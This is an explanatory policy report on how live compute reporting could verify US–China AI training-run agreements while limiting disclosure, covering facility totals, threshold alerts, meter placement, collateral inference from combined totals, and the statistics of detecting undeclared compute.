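# Data Minimization in Live AI Compute Reporting: Facility Totals, Threshold Alerts and Information Barriers

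## What a live compute reporting system would check, and why states resist it

Compute reporting means telling an outside party how much computation a data center has done. In AI policy, it appears mostly in proposals for international agreements. If two rival states agree to limit or announce their largest AI training runs, each will want evidence that the other is complying, and the computers that do the training are an obvious source. A live system would collect that evidence automatically, from meters or software inside the data center, and send it out on a schedule instead of waiting for inspectors to visit. No treaty is known to have set one up. So far there are proposals, a few prototypes and the experience of nuclear arms control, where governments faced a similar problem.

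Measurements good enough to expose cheating also give a rival information about a country's AI programme that the agreement does not call for. Designers therefore aim for data minimization, which means collecting and sending only what is needed to check compliance. Below, the host is the state or company that runs the monitored data center, and the inspector is the rival state or international body that checks compliance. Technical papers often call them the Prover and the Verifier.

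### Chips, operations and training runs

Developers train and run AI models on specialized chips called accelerators, the best known of which are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The unit of work is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as multiplying two numbers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mix of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total speed. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training.

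A chip-hour is one accelerator occupied for one hour. Chip-hours are an imprecise measure of the work done, which is counted in FLOP, because accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A chip's utilization is the share of its theoretical top speed that it achieves.

Training produces a model, and for the most advanced models it ties together thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference runs a finished model to answer its users, and it breaks up into many small jobs. The same chips can do both, so a host can move a data center from one to the other without buying new hardware.

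Large training runs look easier to monitor than most of what states do with software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several reasons. Frontier models need enormous amounts of computation, and the amount used for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The hardware needs a lot of space and power. A government can withhold chips from someone, but it cannot withhold an algorithm that has already spread. Computation can also be counted, and one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

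Locating a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. According to an article in the US national security publication War on the Rocks, one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A satellite image of the roof and power lines looks the same in each case.

### The reference agreement

The same War on the Rocks article describes a demanding but simple agreement that states could make. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and neither could carry out such a run undeclared or unmonitored. The article doesn't specify the amount. This section uses 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for a domestic reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. It also adds a requirement that every declared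 data center report its computing automatically, and refers to the combined terms as the reference agreement.

A live compute reporting system would let each side train models of any size, provided it gives notice, and in return each would get warning of the other's training runs. This is a weaker agreement than a cap, and it appeals only to states that do not expect a short lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly. A leading state that did expect this would have little reason to join.

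In the War on the Rocks version, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access when the two did not match. In a variant described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the company that rents out the computers confirms the notification before granting access. This works where the developer and the provider are separate firms. A state laboratory with its own data center has no outside provider to confirm the notification, and that is probably the case that matters most to a rival.

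### What reports can and cannot check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper circulated before formal peer review, divides verification into four subgoals. To check declared uses of computing, the inspector must confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the host claims, and that those models have the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a safety test. To check for undeclared uses, the inspector must confirm that the host has accounted for all the computing at known data centers, and that nobody has hidden data centers or a large scattered collection of chips.

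Automatic reports can help answer two questions from this list: are the declared uses as described, and is any computing at known sites unaccounted for? They provide no information about safety tests, which require someone to run the model. They also can't find hidden sites, since a meter only measures the building that contains it. If a state trains its largest model in a secret data center, the reports from its declared sites can all be accurate while the state is in breach. Chip inventories, satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies have to cover that case.

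A host could also evade detection by splitting one training run across several firms or countries so that no single site stands out. War on the Rocks treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, because even if each site's figure is right, the inspector still has to work out which figures belong together. Better algorithms raise a third difficulty that no meter can fix. If developers learn to get more capability out of each FLOP, a run below 10^26 FLOP may produce the kind of model that the limit was meant to flag.

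Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that record physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They judge that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but that hosts will probably be able to get around the technical layers until substantial research and engineering has been done. A reporting system of the kind in the reference agreement would use the technical layers, so it would have the same weakness.

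### An example facility

Take a data center with 100,000 accelerators, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 35% utilization. In a day it does

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

At that rate, a run on the whole site reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days, using some 79 million chip-hours. A run on a quarter of the chips takes about 132 days.

This result depends heavily on the 35% utilization figure. With the same number of chips and the same chip-hours per day, the site would cross the limit in 23 days at 50% utilization and in 58 days at 20%. An inspector who knows only the chip-hours therefore has to guess the FLOP, and the host benefits if the guess is low. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilization a given workload can reach on a given cluster, and the power draw that goes with it, among the open research problems.

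The example also shows how to account for a known site's compute. Over a 30-day month the facility does about 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the host declares a training run that used 5 × 10^25 and inference that used 3 × 10^25. That leaves about 1.1 × 10^25, nearly an eighth of the site's output. The remainder might be small experiments, an error in the assumed utilization, or an undeclared run that would pass 10^26 in a little over nine months at that rate. The subtraction is useful only if the total doesn't come from the host's own declarations, so Baker and colleagues would estimate it with sensors such as power meters. To test the declared part, they would have physically secured computers repeat portions of the work and check whether the results match.

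The definition of large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months includes some use below the reference limit. Five thousand of the example's chips running for six months do about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a quarter of the amount that would require a declaration.

The facility is similar in size to the cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought into use in Memphis in 2024. The largest sites now have several times that computing power. A site five times as powerful as the example would reach 10^26 FLOP in under seven days, and the run would be over before a monthly report arrived. An undeclared run of the same size on a tenth of the site's capacity would take about 66 days, and monthly reports could reveal it only as a 10% discrepancy in a total that nobody can measure exactly.

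### The ladder of detail

How much data the inspector receives is a choice, and the options can be ranked from least to most. The table shows how much data each would produce at the example facility for a single measured quantity. A bit can record the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| Level of detail | What leaves the site | Volume at the example facility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-chip telemetry | Readings from every accelerator, such as activity, power draw or traffic to other chips | 8.6 billion readings a day, at one per second |
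| Per-rack figures | A sum or average for each cabinet of chips | 4.5 million readings a day, at 32 chips per rack and one reading a minute |
| Facility total | One figure for the whole site over a period, such as chip-hours in a month | One number a month |
| Range | The band in which the total falls | At most two bits a month, with four bands |
| Threshold alert | Only the fact that the site has crossed an agreed limit | At most one bit a month |

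As reporting moves from per-chip telemetry to threshold alerts, the inspector learns less, by design, but has to trust more. With per-chip telemetry, an inspector can add up the readings and look for a pattern typical of training. With an alert, a device on the host's premises does the adding, and a month without alerts means either that the site stayed under the limit or that somebody tampered with the device. The sensors may be just as detailed in both cases, but less information leaves the building. Sealed measuring equipment and cryptographic proofs are both attempts to make that information believable.

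A facility total or a threshold alert can help show that a site has computing left over. It is harder to establish whether a declared run was the one the host described, and no single number for the site will settle that.

### Why states resist, and where the US–China talks stand

Hosts resist reporting because even a bare total, combined with other intelligence, can help a rival judge how fast the host could mobilize computing power, and the access that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike. Technical arguments cannot settle how much reporting and access to require. War on the Rocks describes the 1963 negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government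 could accept, and the treaty the two sides signed that year did not ban underground tests.

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI, but public accounts of it do not indicate that they have discussed verifying compute. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments' September statements announced a forum for exchanging views on risks and benefits, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a further exchange in November. The American statement uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

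On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would count as a reportable incident, and the governments had announced no separate date for the November exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether a separate round took place. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told EconoTimes readers to expect modest steps at first, perhaps limited exchanges of technical information that is not sensitive.

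Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compute reports would be of little use for this, since a targeting decision takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training does.

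Even with more political will, there may be nobody able to do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September agreement, argues that in both countries the bodies that can evaluate advanced models have little power, while the powerful ones lack the expertise to do so. It forecasts a loose set of technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures over one to two years, rather than a single arms control treaty. An earlier channel, opened in Geneva in May 2024, ended after the change of administration in Washington.

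The United States unilaterally restricts Chinese computing power through export controls. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened them again in November, including for chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an AI safety "pact" at the Manchester summit a year later. According to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, few people know what form the pact would take, and both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to it.

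## What compute reports give away

A host has to assume that the inspector's intelligence services will see any information the inspector receives. During the Cold War, US and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and both governments quietly accepted this, according to Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a study of how new technology affects arms control.

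Some of this exposure is avoidable. An inspector who comes to look at one battleship may notice other things at the naval base or carry away dust from it on their shoes. A well-designed instrument could check the battleship without picking up any of that. But sometimes the data needed to verify compliance is itself secret. An inspector has to know where a base is to verify that it holds no banned weapons, and an enemy could use that location to target the base in a war. Vaynman argues that no change of method can prevent this kind of exposure.

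### A definition of a minimal report

In the strictest sense, a report is minimal if it would be the same whatever the site's chips did during the reporting period, as long as the site complied. Whether the site served chatbot users all month, ran thousands of small experiments or stood half empty, the inspector gets an identical message and learns only that the site complied.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to limit what government and military data centers disclose. Secure devices attached to the chips would check how the host used the chips. The site would have no connection to outside networks, and only "minimal, verifiable statements of compliance" would leave it.

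The definition needs some care. The inspector already knows about the large runs that the host has declared, so the fair comparison is between compliant histories with the same declarations. Sensors also make mistakes, so a single history could set off an alert one month and not the next. What has to match is the probability of each possible message:

P(r | h) = P(r | h′)

for every report r, and every pair of compliant histories h and h′ with the same declarations. Suppose the false alarm rate is 1% for every compliant site. Then an alert reveals nothing about the work being done at any of them. If the rate is 1% for a quiet site and 20% for a busy one just under the limit, a year of alerts will show the inspector which kind of site it is dealing with. (Differential privacy, a technique based on adding random noise, relaxes the equation by letting the two probabilities differ by a small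 agreed factor.)

Timing counts as part of the report too. If a site's report arrives late whenever its network fails, the inspector learns about the failures.

A device that sends "compliant" every month regardless of what happens meets this definition of minimality, but it would never reveal a violation. The parties therefore also want violations to produce a different report, with a detection probability high enough for the inspector.

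### What a rival could learn at each level of detail

Per-chip telemetry reveals the most of any compute report. Readings from chips in the same training run tend to rise and fall together, while inference follows users' daily habits. A rival with second-by-second readings could therefore tell when each run starts and ends and how many chips it uses. It could also count chip failures and measure how long operators take to replace the failed chips. A cluster of short runs followed by a long one would show how quickly a laboratory moves from experiments to full-scale training.

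*Proving the Negative* (Mark Daley, 2026), the War on the Rocks article behind the reference agreement, lists what a monitor might request to check that a run stayed under the threshold: chip inventories, the connections between chips, utilization, network traffic and the workload itself. Daley writes that the monitor could learn from these where a state's computing bottlenecks are, which facilities support national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable industrial process.

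Far coarser records already give some of this away. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), cloud companies at the time had at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers used the hardware. The paper concludes that this was probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate the computation used, without reading any customer's code or data. It was not enough to show what data went into a model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

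A proposal for cloud companies to help US regulators enforce the 2023 executive order described this information as non-confidential because the companies largely had it already. That label fits the relationship between a customer and its supplier, but a rival government could use the same records to see who was training large models and how large those models were.

Per-rack averages hide the detail inside each rack, but they still show a rival the start date, end date and size of a run. With 32 chips per rack, a run on 25,000 chips fills about 780 racks, which would all become busy within minutes of each other. Averaging also makes the failure of a single chip harder to see, though one dead chip still lowers the average of a fully busy rack by about 3%.

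A monthly facility total mostly hides those dates. It still reveals more than whether a site complies, because a busy compliant site and a half-idle one report different totals. It mainly exposes surge capacity, the computing power a host could redirect in an emergency without building anything. The example facility can supply at most 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it reports 54 million, a rival that knows the chip count can work out that an average of 25,000 chips stood idle. A sudden fall in the total might mean an outage, and Daley points out that a record of outages would show how reliable a country's computing base is.

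Reporting ranges instead of exact totals hides changes in a site's compute use while that use stays within one band. With four equal bands of 18 million chip-hours, sites that used 55 million and 70 million send the same report. A rival learns something when a site moves between bands, which will happen often if the site's use is normally near a boundary.

A threshold alert can reveal more than it needs to, depending on what it counts. Suppose it fires when the whole site does more than 10^26 FLOP in a month. The example facility does about 9.1 × 10^25 at 35% utilization, so raising utilization to 40% would set off the alert without any large training run. A rival would then learn from the alert that the site had become more productive, which is not a violation.

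An alert based on unexplained computation comes closer. The device would subtract the declared uses from the total and fire only if too much was left over. The host would also have to tell the device about its inference and smaller jobs, which the reference agreement does not require it to declare. Otherwise a popular chatbot would look like a secret training run. The device would then hold a detailed record of the site's work, and the host would need assurance that none of it could leak.

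### Ownership, use and targets

Even a minimal report is tied to a site, so the inspector needs a list of sites. To judge whether the figures are plausible, the inspector also needs some idea of how many chips each site has.

Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns large computing clusters less sensitive than declarations of how the owners use them. The usage declarations they propose would contain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code, which are an AI company's core intellectual property and valuable to anyone who stole them. Information about the data centers is less directly useful to a competitor. Baker and colleagues accept that an adversary could use it to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same danger. Deterrence and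 physical shielding could also reduce the risk.

This ranking is convincing for the detailed declarations it was meant to cover, but it doesn't apply to every report on the ladder. A monthly total of chip-hours contains no weights or code. For a state worried mainly about attack, a list of sites with their chip counts could be more dangerous than a year of such totals. The nuclear precedent is also imperfect, because engineers built missile silos to survive attack, while a data center is usually a large building that depends on exposed power lines and cooling equipment.

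A rival probably already knows about the largest sites. Vaynman argues that using information for verification creates no new exposure if a state can collect it without the other side's consent, for instance by satellite. This argument applies to the location of a big commercial data center, but much less to the number of chips inside.

Compute reporting is harder at military sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centers off sensitive military installations, because inspections and compute tracking there could leak unrelated secrets. It also recommends keeping them apart from other power-hungry computing, because sharing a site would make checks on total electricity use ineffective. It rates both measures as highly feasible within one to two years. Separation has a drawback for defence ministries, though, because if military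 AI work moves into its own buildings, any report from one of them will be about military AI work.

### How harmless totals combine

Collateral inference means learning something secret from data released for another purpose. It makes the ladder of detail less safe than it looks, because the ladder ranks reports one at a time, while a rival will keep all of them and can combine them.

Suppose the example facility has four halls of 25,000 chips each. Halls A, B and C serve paying customers, and hall D works for the defence ministry. The treaty report gives one total for the whole site, and the cloud company that runs halls A, B and C publishes its own total for investors. Neither report gives a separate figure for hall D, which could supply at most 18 million chip-hours in 30 days.

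| 30-day period | Whole site (chip-hours) | Halls A, B and C (chip-hours) | Difference (chip-hours) | Share of hall D's capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 61.2 million | 46.8 million | 14.4 million | 80% |
| Second | 63.0 million | 45.9 million | 17.1 million | 95% |
| Third | 50.4 million | 46.8 million | 3.6 million | 20% |

A rival can subtract one column from the other and learn that hall D was busy for two months and then nearly empty. The drop could mean maintenance or the end of a training run, and if it was a training run, the rival now knows roughly when it ended. At 35% utilization, the hall did about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in those two months. That is well under the limit, so the host complied with the agreement and had no duty to tell anyone.

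Rounding does little to prevent this. If both organizations round to the nearest 5 million chip-hours, the differences become 15, 20 and 5 million. The hall can't supply 20 million, so the rival takes that figure to mean "nearly full" and reaches the same conclusion.

Overlapping reporting periods expose single days, just as overlapping areas expose single halls. Suppose a site reports a 30-day total every day, expecting the long period to hide short-term changes. Today's total minus yesterday's equals the newest day's use minus the use on the day that just dropped out of the window. If reporting began when the site opened, use on all earlier days was zero, so the inspector can work out each day's use exactly, one after another.

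Outside data can substitute for the second total. For instance, an estimate of the site's electricity use would help a rival convert chip-hours into FLOP. Daley lists satellite images, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements as other sources a rival could combine with even a narrow compliance report. He also argues that a sequence of aggregate reports may show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. Because the host can't take back a report and the rival can store everything, the host has to consider what analysts might infer years later with better AI tools.

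### Counting the bits

One way to compare reports is to count the information in them. A 16-bit reading can take 65,536 different values. At one such reading per chip per second, the example facility sends

100,000 × 16 × 86,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10^11 bits a day,

or about 17 gigabytes. This is a ceiling, since consecutive readings from a chip are usually similar and a good compression program would shrink the file. Per-rack figures of the same precision, sent every minute, come to 72 million bits a day. A monthly total exact to the chip-hour needs 27 bits, and a choice of four bands needs two.

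An alert carries less than one bit if the inspector already expects the answer. For a message that fires with probability p, the average information is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If an alert has a 1% chance of firing on any day, H is about 0.08 bits per day. Over 30 independent days that adds up to 2.4 bits, slightly more than one monthly report in four bands carries. So a smaller message can carry more information in total if it is sent more often.

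The 0.08 bits is also the most the inspector can learn about the host each day. If the alerts are all false alarms that occur equally often at every compliant site, the inspector receives 0.08 bits a day but learns nothing about the site's work.

Bit counts are most useful against bulk theft. Suppose someone tampers with the sensors to smuggle out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each. Hiding those 1.6 × 10^13 bits in the per-chip telemetry would take about four months if the thief could use all of it. At one bit a day, it would take about 44 billion years. This is why Baker and colleagues want tests on sensitive models to return only a small result such as "pass" or "fail", and want hosts to limit how much the monitoring devices can transmit.

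They add that a host who can predict part of the outgoing message should check its content as well as its length. With a minimal report, a compliant host can predict everything apart from false alarms, which leaves very little room for a hidden message.

Two reports of equal length can differ greatly in strategic value. About 42 bits are enough to identify one 10-metre square anywhere on the Earth's surface, and to a missile planner they could be worth more than a year of temperature readings from 100,000 chips. One bit could reveal that a country's largest data center had just switched to emergency work, but it would be worth almost nothing to a rival whose spies had already reported the switch. A better guide than length is Vaynman's test of how much extra vulnerability a small increase in transparency creates, although nobody can calculate it.

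### Filterability

Daley turns these worries into a design requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should make the compliance answer technically and institutionally separable from everything else it collects, and the host should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He builds on Vaynman's idea of "demonstrable control", under which states can set the scope, precision and frequency of collection and prove to each other that they have kept to those settings.

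A minimal report satisfies only part of the filterability requirement, which covers the whole monitoring channel and not just the message. A device might send one harmless bit a month but still keep a year of detailed readings in its memory, or leak them through radio emissions. Daley wants the technical body that runs the system to state which adversary it is defending against, then test how much information leaks when someone combines the answers to many queries with other data. He also wants limits on how long the system keeps data, and records that the host can audit.

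To convince the host that a sensor collects nothing extra, the inspector may have to reveal how its monitoring technology works, which it may have reasons to keep secret.

Daley doesn't claim that anyone has achieved filterability. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but says this work does not show that a whole system would withstand a hostile state. Whether monitoring of frontier computing can meet the standard "remains conjecture". Rules on the reporting channel also can't limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere, so the hall D calculation would still work if a spy supplied the second total.

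He expects the problem to reinforce itself. A host that fears collateral inference supplies less data, which leaves the inspector less certain and so more likely to ask for greater access. Better analysis may help the inspector detect some of what it would otherwise miss, but it also gives the host more reason to fear what can be inferred from the data it does supply.

### The case for worrying less

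In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, calls for AI companies to publish much more about how far they have automated their own research, including how they divide their computing between training, other research and commercial inference. IFP considers commercial and geopolitical concerns about the sensitivity of this information "manageable".

IFP argues that publishing industry-wide technical metrics is unlikely to change the balance between the United States and China, because leading companies in both countries probably understand most of them already. For facts about individual companies, it argues that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about, and thinks some especially sensitive information should go only to the US government.

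This argument concerns public oversight of companies, and only part of it applies to a treaty. Reporting something a rival already knows does little harm, whoever the audience is, which is a good reason not to treat every chip count as a state secret. The public-interest argument is much weaker for a military data center, because a government would have to see a benefit to its own security before disclosing anything. IFP also doesn't treat all workload data as harmless. It wants to fund verification technologies that include power meters that infer what type of work a data center is doing without sensitive information leaving the building. If power readings can identify the type of work, a host has reason to keep the raw readings on site.

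In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen make a more specific proposal, that AI companies publish the percentage of their computing that goes to each broad activity, perhaps every two weeks. Each company would keep the detailed logs, which record the user, chip type, time, model and data for each job, in its own database, and a third-party auditor would verify the published figures. In their example, 64% of computing goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle.

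Percentages hide the size of the company's computing stock, but they would hide less if a treaty also required facility totals. If the example facility were a company's only site, a rival could calculate from the reports that the idle 7% was about 7,000 chips, which is the company's surge capacity.

Dean and Larsen designed their disclosures to help verify a slowdown in AI development, for which the parties need to know the share of computing spent on capabilities research. Under the reference agreement, the inspector needs to know only whether a large training run went undeclared. A host that published the same percentages would show its rival the pace of its research every two weeks without telling the inspector whether there had been an undeclared run.

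## Facility totals in place of per-chip data

A facility total is the least detailed report on the ladder that still lets the inspector subtract the declared uses precisely and check the remainder for an undeclared run. But honest sites have remainders too, because nobody can measure the total or the declared uses exactly.

### Adding up unlike chips

The easiest total to compute is chip-hours, the hours of all the site's chips added up over the month. Baker and colleagues consider this a fairly coarse but practical measure, since the industry already bills by it and meters can detect several physical effects of a busy chip.

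Adding up compute across different types of chip is harder. A new chip does as much computing in an hour as an old one does in several, so the parties need a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. People already interpret regulations this way. For example, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* converts the licence threshold in the November 2026 US rule on rented overseas data centers to roughly 760 H100s.

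The exchange rate between chips depends on the measure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as ways to quantify computing resources, and a chip can be far ahead on one of these and only slightly ahead on another. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips for inference using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that covers memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second.

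By that index, the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Measured in peak 8-bit operations, it grew only 2.6 times. The index rates one Nvidia GB300 as equal to eight H200s, an older Nvidia model, but the GB300's lead in peak operations is much smaller. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

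Suppose a site has 50,000 H200s and 50,000 GB300s, and the host secretly trains a model on 20,000 of the H200s. The secret run takes up 11% of the site's capacity if the parties count a GB300 as 2.5 H200s, which reflects its peak speed, but only 4% if they count it as eight, which makes the run much easier to miss. Since the reference agreement sets its limit in FLOP, it should also convert between chips by peak speed, and the parties would need a procedure for rating each new chip before it enters service.

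They also have to agree on which work counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) names this as a key challenge for any compute rule and looks for standards that are hard to game. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task, and developers then train it on the results. Generating the attempts is inference, and its meter readings can look much like those from answering customers. If the agreement counts only the computation that updates the model, a host can do much of the work of a large training run and call it inference.

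### Subtracting the declared uses

Suppose the host has declared a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the inspector's meters count chip-hours. To compare the two, the inspector has to convert one into the other. The simplest method in Baker and colleagues assumes that the host ran the job efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization).

Each chip at the example facility peaks at 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. At 35% utilization the declared run accounts for 39.7 million chip-hours, and at 50% it accounts for 27.8 million. The difference of 11.9 million is a sixth of what the site can supply in a month.

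An error can cause a false alarm or leave room for undeclared work. If the inspector assumes 50% and an honest host manages only 35%, a sixth of the site seems to be doing undeclared work. If the inspector assumes 35% and the host has quietly reached 50%, the host has 11.9 million spare chip-hours, enough for 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it did this every month, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in under five months.

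Baker and colleagues want the inspector to err on the high side, which closes the loophole but leaves honest hosts with the problem. They suggest that the inspector assume the best utilization achievable in practice instead of a theoretical maximum, and offer technical help to any host that falls short. This would teach a rival to run its chips better, but they think compensation could make this more politically acceptable, and that the possible gain is limited because training runs commonly reach about 50% utilization already.

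Another method estimates the operations that the chips really performed, using their electricity consumption:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt,

where P is the power the chips draw and e is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. The second quantity is the difficult one. It changes with the type of operation, the temperature, the clock speed and the wear on the chip. When a chip runs faster, its operations rise in proportion but its power draw rises in a more complicated way.

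Training also deliberately repeats some operations, because recalculating a result can be more efficient than fetching it from memory. Suppose the chips perform 6 × 10^25 operations to complete a run of 5 × 10^25. An inspector who makes no allowance for repeats would find 10^25 operations unexplained. But if the inspector does allow for them, a host that has found a way to train without repeating anything could use those 10^25 operations for other work undetected.

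Even with a perfect meter, a host may be able to explain the same readings in more than one way. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with two servers. Based on power use, the first could have done 100 FLOP of job A or 200 of job B, and the second could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The host declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. In fact it ran B on the first and A on the second, completing 200 of each. It has done 200 FLOP of secret work, and its declaration still matches every reading. They propose rejecting declarations that assign jobs to servers this inefficiently.

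The inspector could also compare patterns over time, counting a chip-hour as explained only if its power draw or data traffic matched what the declared job should produce. This helps when a host has found a more efficient way to train, since the new method may change the pattern. However, a host might be able to fit a job into fewer chip-hours without changing its pattern, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether that is practical. The comparison also requires detailed readings over time, which a facility total is supposed to keep from the inspector.

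### Where the meters go

The RAND paper explains that more precise power measurements require more equipment. A few standard electricity meters could record the power draw of a whole data center. The parties would measure individual servers by attaching a meter to each power distribution unit. Measuring single chips precisely may require redesigning the servers to fit a device between each chip and its power supply.

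Coarser metering has larger errors because the inspector has to estimate the power used by more equipment, such as processors, network chips and the cooling plant, and subtract it to find what the accelerators used. Suppose the example facility draws 120 megawatts, of which the accelerators use 70, other server parts use 20, and cooling and everything else use 30. Suppose also that the inspector's estimate of the non-accelerator power is 5% off.

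| Position of the meters | Equipment needed | Power to subtract | Error in the accelerators' power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole site | A few standard meters | 50 MW | 3.6% |
| Server | 12,500 meters, at eight chips per server | 20 MW | 1.4% |
| Chip | 100,000 devices inside the servers | None | None from this source |

For the host, though, server meters are riskier than a site meter. They can record which chips worked together and which servers failed, while a site meter can't record those facts, so nobody can extract them from it later. Even if only a monthly total leaves the building, and the inspector receives the same message either way, a host with server meters must protect the memory of thousands of devices.

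Baker and colleagues propose keeping the data on site. Inspectors would read the device logs in person, under the host's supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants, and the host could open a random sample of the devices to check for unauthorized functions. A live system is faster but loses part of this protection, because the facility total has to leave the site.

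Any electrical method also has to rule out power that bypasses the meter. The inspectors would look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and they could compare the readings with the heat the building gives off. Measurements must also be frequent enough, or random enough, that the host can't slow its chips down just before each one.

### The smallest discrepancy a total can reveal

Suppose, optimistically, that the parties reduce the combined error from the meters and the declared uses to 2% of the site's monthly output. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the 1.4% from the server meters above leaves room for only another 1.4% from everything else. For comparison, when Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

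Take 2% as the standard deviation of the error, and assume that errors follow a normal distribution. The inspector starts by choosing a false alarm rate. To keep it at 1%, the alarm line has to be 2.33 standard deviations above zero, so an unexplained remainder of up to 4.7% of the site's output passes without comment. A real violation of exactly 4.7% would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push the reading down as up. To catch a violation 95% of the time, it has to be a further 1.64 standard deviations above the line:

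smallest detectable discrepancy = (2.33 + 1.64) × 2% ≈ 8%.

The example facility does about 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP a month, so the limit is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The chance of detection drops quickly below that limit. A 4% discrepancy sets off the alarm 37% of the time, and a 2% discrepancy 9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that a compliant host accounts for all of its computing. The host in the first worked example, which declared a training run and some inference, left 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained. That is 12% of the site's output and would almost certainly set off the alarm, even if all of it went to small experiments. So the inspector can achieve a detection limit of 8% only if the host also accounts for work that the reference agreement doesn't require it to declare.

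A patient host would keep a secret run below the monthly detection limit and continue it for many months, so the inspector should also add up the monthly totals. How much this helps depends on the type of error. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel. Over 12 months, the error grows by a factor of √12, about 3.5, while the secret run's total compute grows twelvefold. The detection limit for the year is then about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.3% of the site's annual output.

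If the error is a constant bias, it doesn't cancel from month to month. A meter that reads 2% low in January because of a calibration mistake will still read 2% low in December, and an estimate based on the wrong utilization figure will be off by the same percentage all year. The limit for the year is then twelve times the monthly limit, about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just under the 10^26 that the agreement requires a host to declare. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of error.

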